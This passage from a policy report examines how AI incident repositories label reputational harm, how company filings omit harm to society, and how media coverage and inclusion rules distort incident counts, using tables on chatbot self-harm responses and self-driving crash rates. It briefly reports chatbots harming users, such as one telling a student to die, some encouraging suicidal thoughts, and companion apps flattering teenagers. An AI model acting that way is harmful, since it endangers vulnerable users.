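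Legal risk is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. A company that must report every sandbox escape may decide to look for fewer of them. The Commission has tried to reassure companies that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and GovAI's safe harbour would go further. But if the safe harbour kept reports out of court, a company in Hugging Face's position could find it harder to prove what had happened to it.

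## Do reputational categories displace harm to users, third parties and society?

The EU, California and New York do not list damage to reputation among the events that developers must report. The AIID, the OECD and AIAAIC all count it as a harm, whether the reputation is a person's or a company's. A policymaker who sees many "reputational" incidents may wrongly conclude that AI mostly causes bad publicity, and pay less attention to the people whom AI systems defraud, injure or discriminate against.

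Abercrombie and colleagues, who wrote AIAAIC's taxonomy, warn that putting an event in a category can make it seem less important, because a harm may be devastating for one person or group and barely noticeable to everyone else. They also argue that traditional taxonomies concentrate on harm to companies, public bodies and states.

### Whose reputation?

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2024 incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* includes a case, reported by the news site Vice in 2023, in which high-school students made a deepfake of a principal threatening Black students. An annotator could label both cases "reputational", even though the principal's reputation was at risk because of threats the principal never made and Google's because of something its product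 really did.

AIAAIC lists two reputational harms. Defamation is the use of technology to create or spread false perceptions. "Loss of confidence/trust" is a "misleading or unfair" change in how others view someone that makes it harder to maintain relationships, raise capital or recruit people, for example. A literal reading excludes Google, since nobody who thought less of Gemini after reading its message was misled. But raising capital and recruiting are mainly problems for organisations, so annotators could easily apply the label to any embarrassed company.

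AIAAIC's "financial and business" type covers companies too. If customers leave a company after an unfair scandal, an annotator could reasonably record both the lost trust and the lost income, though this gives the company two labels for one scandal.

The OECD's definition separates people from organisations more clearly, because Perset and Aranda put a person's reputation under rights and an organisation's under property. But the OECD monitor has a single "reputational" filter that covers both. The monitor's written explanations sometimes identify who was harmed. For example, when students cheated in exams using smart glasses, its software gave the reason "a harm to communities and institutions". But users cannot filter incidents by the content of these explanations.

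CSET's taxonomy has no reputational category. Of the nine taxonomies Abercrombie and colleagues compare, only four have one: those of AIAAIC, the OECD, the privacy group EPIC and researchers at Sony.

### One deepfake under three taxonomies

The table shows how an annotator might code the principal's case. The CSET column uses the version of CSET's taxonomy that annotators apply to the AIID.

| Possible harmed party | AIAAIC | OECD | CSET |
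|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | Impersonation; defamation | Violation of rights, through damage to a person's reputation | No category for the damaged reputation |
| Black students | Harassment or intimidation; perhaps anxiety | Violation of rights, through hate speech; harm to health if the video distressed them | Detrimental content |
| The school | Loss of trust, if people unfairly blamed it | Harm to property, through damage to an organisation's reputation | No category for the damaged reputation |

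CSET has no reputational category, which makes the harm to the principal harder to find. The harm to the students can still be recorded, because a racist threat against a group fits "detrimental content". AIAAIC's scheme can cover everyone harmed if the annotator looks beyond the person in the video. The OECD's definition also covers all three parties, but the principal and the students fall in the same class, so a reader who saw only the class would not know that the video harmed them in different ways.

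If an annotator had to choose one label and picked "defamation", the record would be about harm to the principal, and someone searching for racist threats would not find it. Recording the harmed party separately, as the AIID does, would help. Atherton and McGregor also define the deployer (whoever runs or uses the system in the real world) separately, so a reader can find and set aside records in which the only harmed party is the company that deployed the system.

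### Displacement by labelling

When a scheme limits the number of labels or ranks them, recording one harm can leave another out of the statistics. The ten incidents below are invented. The "headline" column gives the harm a news story might emphasise, and the "gravest" column gives the one an annotator might choose if told to put serious harm to people first.

| Invented incident | All harms | Headline | Gravest |
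|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video shows a teacher shouting abuse | Reputational (teacher); psychological | Reputational | Psychological |
| Fake nude image of a student circulates | Reputational (student); psychological | Reputational | Psychological |
| Shop's chatbot insults a customer | Reputational (shop); psychological | Reputational | Psychological |
| Airline's chatbot misstates the refund rules | Reputational (airline); financial | Reputational | Financial |
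| Hiring tool rejects older applicants | Reputational (employer); financial; rights | Rights | Rights |
| Cloned voice tricks a pensioner into sending money | Financial; psychological | Financial | Financial |
| Robotaxi hits a cyclist | Physical; reputational (operator) | Physical | Physical |
| Search summary wrongly calls a man a criminal | Reputational (man) | Reputational | Reputational |
| Hospital's AI tool exposes patients' records | Rights; reputational (hospital) | Rights | Rights |
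| Company's AI-made advert attracts mockery | Reputational (company) | Reputational | Reputational |

The counts depend heavily on the rule:

| Harm type | One label, from the headline | One label, the gravest | All harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Psychological | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Financial | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Physical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 19 |

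If annotators choose one label from the headline, reputational harm is the most common label and psychological harm goes uncounted, although four people suffered it. If they choose the gravest harm instead, they rarely count reputational harm. Recording every harm gives the highest reputational count, nine out of ten, but leaves no harm out. A high reputational count therefore does not by itself show that other harms have been displaced. It would still mislead anyone who assumed that the nine harmed parties were people, since six are organisations.

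AIAAIC sets no limit on how many labels an incident can have, so one label never displaces another. The AI Incident Database (2026), however, grouped incidents by "central harm" in its roundup for February to April. One group combines reputational damage with doxxing and the misuse of people's identities or likenesses. Another contains 11 cases of sexual deepfakes, intimate-image abuse and similar harassment. This grouping displaces some reputational harm, because a count based on it would miss the damage that a fake nude does to its subject's reputation.

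### Displacement by selection

A harm can also go uncounted because the incident that caused it never enters the repository. If journalists covered only the six invented incidents that embarrassed a company or hospital, the repository would omit the fake video, the fake nude, the cloned voice and the false accusation. Even annotators who listed every harm would find one psychological harm instead of four, and two financial harms instead of three.

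This risk is most obvious for AIAAIC, which deliberately admits controversies and began as a study of companies' reputational risks. But *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 related reports, found that controversial incidents provide valuable evidence about how society reacts to harm. It also found that knowing who was responsible did not necessarily lead to more accountability, and that the response depended on who had built the technology, whom it harmed and how badly. A repository that excluded controversies would lose much of the material for such research.

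Some evidence also counts against the idea that events enter repositories mainly because they embarrass AI companies. Allmendinger and colleagues combined records from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents. Of these, 3,828 (43%) involved malicious actors or misuse. In 1,706 of those cases, they found no named organisation that had provided or deployed the system, so no identifiable AI company had a reputation at stake. These cases may still have needed a famous victim or a shocking story to attract attention.

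The same dataset shows how much selection can matter. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to compare incidents with what companies tell US investors, so they had to limit the incidents to those involving companies with suitable filings. They report that this reduced misuse from 43% of the incidents to 8%, and raised failures of AI systems' safety and capabilities from 13% to 30%. Somebody who saw only the filtered incidents would think that AI causes more harm by malfunctioning than through misuse, and would miss many victims of scams and deepfakes.

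### Who suffers the recorded harms?

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Megan Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, addresses this question most directly. The team took incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC and kept the 499 in which generative AI was at fault. They excluded the OECD monitor because software selects its entries. Two researchers trained together on a random tenth of the cases, then coded the rest independently and resolved every disagreement through discussion. They recorded up to two harmed parties and two harms per incident, keeping the most severe harms if they found more than two.

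| Harm type | Labels | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | 22% |
| Political and economic | 106 | 13% |
| Misinformation | 84 | 10% |
| Reputational | 80 | 10% |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | 10% |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | 9% |
| Psychological | 69 | 9% |
| Financial and business | 62 | 8% |
| Privacy and security | 47 | 6% |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | 2% |
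| Physical | 9 | 1% |
| Environmental | 2 | Under 1% |

Reputational harm accounts for a tenth of the labels and applies to at most 16% of the incidents, so it does not dominate the record. Most incidents harmed people or groups who had not used the system. Autonomy harms, which include impersonation and the loss of copyright, affected individuals or organisations other than the end user in all but one case. Political and economic harms affected society in all but one case.

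Reputational harm was the only type that tended to affect the people and organisations directly involved with the system, including developers, companies that deploy AI and individual users. Of the 80 reputational labels, 58 were for loss of confidence or trust and 22 for defamation, so many of them probably describe embarrassed companies. But some could describe individuals, such as a professional who submitted AI-written errors, and the published totals do not separate companies from individuals.

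The limit of two harms per incident may have hidden some reputational damage. The 499 incidents have 802 labels, which implies that about 300 incidents reached the limit. Any further harm in those cases is missing from the totals. Li and colleagues judged severity by the scale of the harmed party and the size of the possible harm, so damage to one person's reputation would often rank below harm to society or a worse harm to the same person. They mention the deepfaked principal as an example of defamation while discussing impersonation, which they classify as an autonomy harm. If the two labels for such a case went to impersonation and a threat against students, the defamation would not be counted.

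Velázquez and three colleagues reached a very different result in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024). They used language models to classify 639 incident reports by what harm occurred, where it originated and whom it affected. According to Li and colleagues, the vast majority of these incidents harmed the person interacting directly with the system, and most harms were not malicious. Among the 499 generative AI incidents, malicious use was the most common cause, with 198 cases.

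Yet autonomy was the most common harm type in both studies, so researchers can agree on the leading type of harm and still disagree about who suffers it. A policymaker who knew only the harm types could not tell whether to protect users from their AI tools or to protect other people from those users.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the technology. Generative AI lets someone harm a person who never touches the system, as when a fraudster clones an executive's voice. They point to a separate study of AI speech generators, by Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, which also found that most harms fell on people other than the user. This explanation is plausible, but at least three other differences could contribute:

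- Velázquez and colleagues published a year earlier, so their reports probably include fewer incidents from the recent growth in deepfakes.
- They relied on language models to assign the labels, while Li and colleagues read and coded every incident themselves.
- Li and colleagues counted people as interacting with a system only if they did so directly and intentionally. Someone whose face a police camera scans would not qualify, but a looser definition might include them.

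Li and colleagues also assumed the worst case when the reports did not establish whether harm had occurred. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the advice was wrong and she suffered greatly. This rule may change the mix of harms recorded as well as their severity. To separate these effects, the same coders would need to apply both methods to the same incidents.

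Neither study tests whether including a reputational category causes other harms to go unrecorded. To test this, researchers would have to label the same incidents with and without the category, keeping the limit on labels the same. The totals do show that a scheme can include a reputational category and still record far more harm to third parties and society. They give little reason to remove the category, though they are a good reason for schemes to record whose reputation suffered.

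### What companies tell investors

Displacement is easier to find in company filings. Companies listed in the United States must disclose material risks (those a reasonable investor would probably consider important) to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If companies saw bad publicity about their AI as a serious threat to their business, many widely reported incidents should appear in these filings.

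Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested this using 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026, 307 of which they could match to 21 US-listed companies. They read the annual, quarterly and current reports that each company filed in the following 12 months and recorded the strongest disclosure they found.

| Strongest disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
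| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A related legal consequence, without naming the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

In 84 cases the general warning matched both the technology and the harm, but in the other 194 the connection was weaker. For example, a company could warn that its AI might contain errors without mentioning the kind of harm that had occurred.

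The seven more substantial disclosures mostly concerned financial losses and formal legal or regulatory action. The property company Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi business, Cruise. Severe harm alone did not seem to prompt substantial disclosure. Companies made such disclosures about only two of the 42 incidents in the severe group, though seven disclosures in total are too few to rule out a link with severity.

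This suggests that companies rarely think bad publicity about one AI incident is important enough to describe to investors. They may still care about their reputations, since a company might apologise, change the product or hire a public relations firm without mentioning the incident in a filing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounts for 86 of the 307 incidents, and one embarrassing chatbot answer may not noticeably affect a company that large. Chincholikar and Chawla also stress that an incident's presence in the AIID does not make it legally material.

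The sample used by Allmendinger and colleagues leaves out privately owned developers, and they report that OpenAI alone is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. But the pattern is similar in Britain, where *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to examine 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed an actual harm.

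### Whom the filings leave out

Allmendinger and colleagues used a more lenient test, which a company could meet by disclosing the type of risk involved without mentioning the incident itself. They compared 1,901 incidents with filings from before and after each event, using a list of 24 risk types. Companies never disclosed the relevant type for 950 incidents, or 50%. The share was 41% when the harm fell on individuals or organisations, 53% when it fell on groups and 78% when it fell on society. The 41% figure combines individuals with organisations, so it does not measure how often filings cover harm to people alone.

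Two incidents involving Alphabet illustrate the gap. The company's filings before and after November 2024 covered the type of risk involved in Gemini's message to the student. Neither filing covered the type involved in that month's changes to Google's search algorithms, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80% and threatened their income and press freedom. The student was using Gemini, but readers of the Turkish sites could lose a source of news without using any Google product.

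Even when companies disclosed a relevant risk, they often described it only as a danger to themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found 951 incidents for which a company disclosed the risk type before or after the event. For 365 of them (38%), the relevant passages mentioned only harm to the company, such as fines, legal liability, lost revenue or damage to its reputation. The share was 64% for failures of AI safety and capabilities.

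The gap is largest for what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, damage to the information people rely on, and the concentration of power. Companies failed to disclose the risk type in 98% of these cases. When the researchers randomly reassigned risk types among each company's incidents within the same year, companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance, compared with the 1% they actually did. Large companies with long lists of AI risks therefore do not explain the gap.

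But companies' filings do cover some harms that have no immediate effect on their finances. For discrimination and toxic content affecting groups or society, the share of incidents with no disclosed risk type fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms when someone can make them pay. A person who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but nobody in particular has a claim over damage to public debate. This explanation is sensible, but they could not test it directly because they had data on disclosures, not costs.

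The matching method may overstate how many harms the filings describe, because almost half of the valid matches rely on a general statement about the company's AI. Using only seven broad risk categories reduces the undisclosed share from 50% to 42%. If any mention of harm from AI counted as a match, the share would still be 26%.

These results are strong evidence that investor filings leave out harm to society, but they are not evidence that the word "reputational" causes the omission. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks that are important to investors, so a company can comply without mentioning a harm that costs it little. Allmendinger and colleagues would therefore add a duty to disclose serious effects on people and society, or have public authorities impose fines large enough to make those effects matter to investors.

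Defenders of the current rules can reply that investors need information about their investments, and that AI regulators should deal with harm to everyone else. This division of work is fair if the regulators' records are public. But under the EU AI Act, companies report serious incidents to authorities, not the public. The Turkish news sites could therefore find their losses missing from Alphabet's filings and have no public regulatory record to check.

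## How inclusion rules and media sourcing distort incident rates

Few of the reports that developers send to regulators become public, so journalists and policymakers use the public repositories to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reported that incidents in the AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October.

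The incident count could be rising because AI systems cause harm more often, because more people use AI, or because journalists write about it more. Atherton, an AIID editor, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

### Why counts and rates can move in opposite directions

The number of incidents in a repository is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × probability of being recorded

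The table applies this to an invented chatbot.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 10 million | 40 million | 80 million |
| Harmful events per million conversations | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Probability of being recorded | 5% | 10% | 2% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 40 | 24 |

In year 2 each conversation is half as likely to cause harm, but the count quadruples because there are four times as many conversations and journalists are twice as likely to cover a case. By year 3 chatbots are no longer novel and journalists cover a smaller share of cases, so the count drops even though the number of harmful events has tripled. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes both effects in the AIID, where public attention inflates the count while use is growing and single incidents may attract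 less coverage once AI becomes routine.

A count that grows 50% a year grows 2.25-fold in two years. If exposure also grew 2.25-fold and the probability of an incident being recorded stayed the same, the harm rate did not change. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites figures of 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and 300 million a year later. If chatbot incidents rose 50% over that year, the harm rate per user would have fallen, unless repositories had also begun to miss a larger share of incidents. But the AIID's total covers cars, cameras and deepfakes as well as chatbots, and no single measure of exposure fits them all.

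The identity also assumes that each harmful event produces one record, but the AIID has a single entry for a romance-scam ring with more than 20,000 victims.

### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues break the probability that a harm is recorded into six filters it must pass. Only the first example in the table is theirs.

| Filter | What has to happen | A harm lost at this point |
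|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody can notice the harm | A credit-scoring model marks down people from certain postcodes, and nobody compares the scores |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises that AI was involved | A rejected job applicant never learns that software screened the applications |
| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | A clinic overwrites a false AI-written note without keeping the original |
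| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | A bank compensates a fraud victim, who agrees to keep quiet |
| Capture | The repository picks up the report | A regional Indonesian newspaper covers a wrongful arrest, but no contributor reads it |
| Scope | The report fits the repository's definition | A study finds that a tool treats thousands of patients unfairly but identifies no particular event |

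Modest losses at each filter compound. If 70% of harms pass each of the six filters, about 12% (0.7⁶) reach the repository, compared with 26% if 80% pass each one. That difference would raise the count 2.2-fold even if the number of harms stayed the same, almost as much as two years of growth at TIME's rate.

Mengesha and colleagues consider a US chatbot's shocking answer likely to be included if it goes viral, and slow, diffuse harm unlikely to be included if the people affected lack the money or the language to publicise it. Suppose that 90% of one kind of harm and 50% of another pass each filter. The repository would then record 53% of the first and 1.6% of the second, so if both were equally common, the first would appear 34 times as often.

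Failures inside AI companies may go uncounted mainly because the companies do not disclose them. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report that companies were examining tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, so a repository would probably reject many of them, but outsiders cannot tell how many would qualify.

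The inclusion rule determines which reports pass the scope filter, so a change in the rule can look like a change in how often incidents occur. For example, the AIID's 2026 guide excludes some studies that its editors would once have counted, and a chart of discrimination incidents could show a fall for this reason alone.

### Chatbots and self-harm, 2024 to 2025

Mengesha and colleagues tested their method on a harm that has drawn heavy press coverage. They looked at conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many an AI system encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They searched the AIID and the OECD monitor for matching incidents, then estimated the true totals from other sources.

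| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AIID | 2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3.0 |
| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

The harm rate fell by about 44%, while the matches in the two repositories rose six- and nearly tenfold. (Mengesha and colleagues print the calculation as 3/1.7 = 0.55, which has the division upside down. It should be 1.7/3, or 0.56 from the totals in the table.)

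They built the estimates in three steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that about 18% were in the United States, and scaled the result up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to AI chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They applied this percentage to every chatbot and every month.
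3. From OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations, they assumed that 60% of responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

The 0.60 for 2024 is therefore an assumption, and the fall in 2025 comes entirely from OpenAI's figures for its newer models. Other companies may not have improved as much. If only ChatGPT improved, and it handled 60% of conversations while every other chatbot stayed at 60% undesired responses, the rate for 2025 would be about 0.44, assuming steady growth in users over the year. That would be a smaller fall.

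The assumption of a constant 0.15% is also doubtful. A survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. If conversations about suicide became more common in the same way, exposure grew more than threefold. Mengesha and colleagues also acknowledge that one user may have several such conversations, and that their method may count a long one more than once.

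Many people who receive an undesired response come to no harm, and a person can die after a chatbot has responded well. The average may also hide a worse trend for some users. Most of the publicised suicides involved teenagers, who are drawn to companion apps that tend to agree with them. Character AI, the largest of these apps, grew from 28 to 45 million monthly users, and nobody has published comparable figures on its responses.

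Mengesha and colleagues allow for each harm total being off by a factor of two and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5, so the 2025 harm rate could be anywhere from about 0.18 to 1.7 times the 2024 rate. They estimate a 58.6% chance that exposure rose while the harm rate fell and a 9.8% chance that both rose, and treat the remaining 31.6% as unclassifiable. A falling rate is the best guess, but the evidence for it is not strong.

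The identity can be used to estimate roughly how much more likely an undesired response became to produce a match. Dividing the AIID's sixfold rise by the growth in exposure and the change in the harm rate gives a factor of 3.6. For the OECD monitor, the factor is 5.8. Some of this increase comes from real growth in press attention, and some comes from entries that do not describe a new case.

### Late articles, duplicates and composite stories

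Mengesha and colleagues read the OECD monitor's matches and removed duplicates and composite stories, which are articles about a pattern, such as chatbots' tendency to give bad advice about suicide, rather than a single event. That left one case from the 8 matches in 2024 and three from the 77 in 2025.

The OECD acknowledges that the monitor is likely to treat articles published after its four-day window as a separate event. This probably matters little for a minor robotaxi crash, which the press stops covering within a week. But a death linked to a chatbot can lead to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement over several years, and coverage of each may start a new entry for the same death.

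Duplication in the monitor grew from eight entries per distinct case in 2024 to about 26 in 2025, perhaps because older cases kept producing news. This growth distorts the trend as well as the totals, whereas constant duplication would inflate only the totals. If the OECD had not finished relabelling its records from before November 2024 when Mengesha and colleagues downloaded the data, they also compared two years labelled by different methods.

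The AIID's matches also needed cleaning. Both 2024 matches were individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful responses, and three were composite stories.

After this cleaning, cases tripled in both repositories, from one to three in the OECD monitor and from two to six in the other. That is in line with the growth in exposure and far below the original increases. The numbers are so small, though, that one more case in the OECD monitor in 2024 would have cut its growth from threefold to 1.5-fold.

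Researchers who pool repositories can carry these problems into their own totals. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* combines 9,705 entries, 72% of them from the OECD monitor, and keeps duplicates when an event appears in more than one repository. This matters little for the paper's purpose, which is to list the ways people respond to incidents, but a trend line from the same data would mostly reflect the monitor's entries and the duplicates.

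### A small group of contributors

Mengesha and colleagues report that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 123 named contributors sent 4,932, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Most contributors submit an incident when they happen to read about one. Some also use keyword alerts, searches and translation tools.

Most submissions to the database come from a few people. *From Incidents to Insights* found that a handful had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one, and that the most prolific were current or former editors. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. Four named people had submitted about half of them, and the top seven submitters, counting "Anonymous" as one, accounted for 70%.

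Atherton alone had submitted 149, or 23%. If Atherton had submitted twice as many, the total would have risen by 23% even if AI had done no more harm. Submitters' personal interests can also affect which kinds of incidents get counted. *From Incidents to Insights* counts seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound, and warns that this focus may come from the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports.

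The number of reports attached to an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is no better as a measure of public interest. One prolific submitter told the researchers they stopped looking for articles when new ones added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

A few experienced editors probably apply the inclusion rule more consistently than thousands of strangers would. But when so few people do the work, the count can change from one year to the next because they spent more or less of their free time on it.

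### English-language news, famous companies and single events

Almost all of the AIID's media reports are in English, according to *From Incidents to Insights*. The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times were its largest sources in Agarwal and Nene's data. Agarwal and Nene also found that 424 of 905 incidents (47%) in the AIAAIC Repository were in the United States, compared with 59 in Britain, 53 in China and 21 in India. The twentyfold gap between the United States and India probably reflects differences in press coverage more than differences in harm, although Americans may well use more AI than Indians.

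The OECD monitor covers more countries, but software can process non-English news less accurately even after finding it. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* used a language model to extract the actions people took after an incident, and the model's errors were concentrated in non-English articles.

Famous companies also attract attention. *From Incidents to Insights* lists 16 large technology companies, including Tesla and OpenAI, and finds at least one of them among the developers or deployers in 35% of AIID incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues list the overrepresentation of large, English-speaking AI companies as one of the main limitations of their study. The 35% share could reflect unfair coverage, but these companies also have a large share of the users. Without a figure for exposure, nobody can separate the two explanations.

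Coverage can also shift blame towards a company that people recognise. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton explained that when a scam spreads on Facebook, journalists mention Meta but often do not find out which tool made the fake video.

News reports favour single, dramatic events over slow harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. It says that growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems are probably undercounted because they rarely produce a reportable event. Every account of harm came through a journalist, a party to a lawsuit, a regulator or a platform, and none came directly from a child.

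The press and the repositories can also reinforce each other. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIID blog post that said deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar finding to a "study". Such coverage may prompt readers to look for more cases and submit them, although the paper does not test this.

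### Self-driving cars, where the miles are known

Self-driving cars are a rare case where outsiders can check a repository against a better source. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID for January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID had zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions in a month.

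The monthly figures were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also used each source to sort the months into six phases, from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to harm that is rare and under control. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.06.

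The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the AIID. Its series appears to include crashes of human-supervised Teslas and incidents outside California, neither of which the state's reports cover. The two series might have matched better in a narrower comparison, but that would have reduced the already small number of incidents per month.

Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage to calculate a rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the AIID's incident count stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so chance could explain it.

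National crash reports provide stronger evidence. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was active within 30 seconds of impact. Mengesha and colleagues combined these reports with estimates of distance driven.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

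Self-driving car crashes fell by about 42% per mile, but the number of reported crashes almost doubled, so the reports alone would make the cars seem more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 91% chance that exposure rose while the rate fell. This is much higher than their estimate for chatbots because the crash count is reliable.

The mileage is less certain. The 2025 figure is extrapolated from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone gives about 4.4 or 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both are below the 2024 figure, so the conclusion holds with either share. The crash data are also flawed, since two companies may report the same crash.

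Incident rates can be calculated for self-driving cars because a few companies run identifiable fleets under government permits, and odometers record the miles driven. Nobody registers the people who make deepfakes or counts the videos they produce, so there is no comparable way to calculate a rate for deepfakes.

### Narrower questions, and when to give no answer

Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to define the question before counting. Their template, called SORT, specifies the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using direct counts if they exist. If there are none, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are too weak, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst should abstain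 from giving an estimate.

The results go into one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm rate falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Both the chatbots and the self-driving cars are labeled "mitigating", although total harm rose in each case. The label could mislead a policymaker planning for the number of victims, so Mengesha and colleagues advise reading it with the underlying estimates.

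Comparing two periods has a mathematical advantage. If *N* is the recorded count, *E* the exposure, *h* the harm rate and *p* the probability of being recorded, then

(N₂/N₁) ÷ (E₂/E₁) = (h₂/h₁) × (p₂/p₁)

If a repository misses 99% of harms in each of two years, the ratio of its counts still gives the right trend, because the share of harms it records, *p*, cancels out. The trend becomes misleading when *p* changes, as it probably did for chatbots once the first lawsuits made news.

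The trend also depends on the question being asked. The incident rate may fall among all US chatbot users while rising among teenagers on companion apps. A narrow question is more useful to someone who has to act on the answer, but it soon leaves too few cases to measure a trend. The software that Mengesha and colleagues wrote to search incident databases should report no trend if either period has fewer than three full matches. The AIID had only two for self-harm in 2024, so its sixfold increase does not meet that minimum.

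They abstained on three other questions:

- **AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms.** Confirmed breaches at large firms in one industry dataset fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The set of organisations contributing data changes every year, and failed attacks mostly go unreported.
- **Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error.** The documented cases number a few a year, and nobody keeps a full count of how often state and local police run searches.
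- **Deepfake investment scams.** Complaints to the FBI about all investment fraud rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but nobody knows how many people scammers approached. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation.

Two of the three involve deliberate attacks, which complicates the trend that TIME reported. Malicious use grew fastest in Booth's figures, up eightfold since 2022, and exposure is hardest to measure for that group. Booth's breakdown also relies on labels from a language model that its developers had not fully validated.

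Abraham and colleagues tried to estimate exposure to deepfakes from the number of stars, or bookmarks, that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub. They also adjusted for public attention using Google search data. In the adjusted series, deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. But a tool's popularity with programmers is a poor guide to how many fakes people make with it, and Abraham and colleagues accept that the result reflects reporting more than risk.

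They prefer to have experts interpret the data, as public-health agencies do during an epidemic. To demonstrate this, they used AIID reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise began and ended major operations in California, and two of these dates matched important changes in the state's collision data. They already had the state's data, so hindsight may have helped. Still, an expert panel can reach a judgement where a strict method would produce no estimate, and policymakers without an estimate may go back to the raw count.

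### Estimating harms that nobody recorded

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, tagging them, and checking how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the logic of this method, called capture-recapture. If the second catch contains many tagged fish, the population is probably small. In its simplest form, the estimate is

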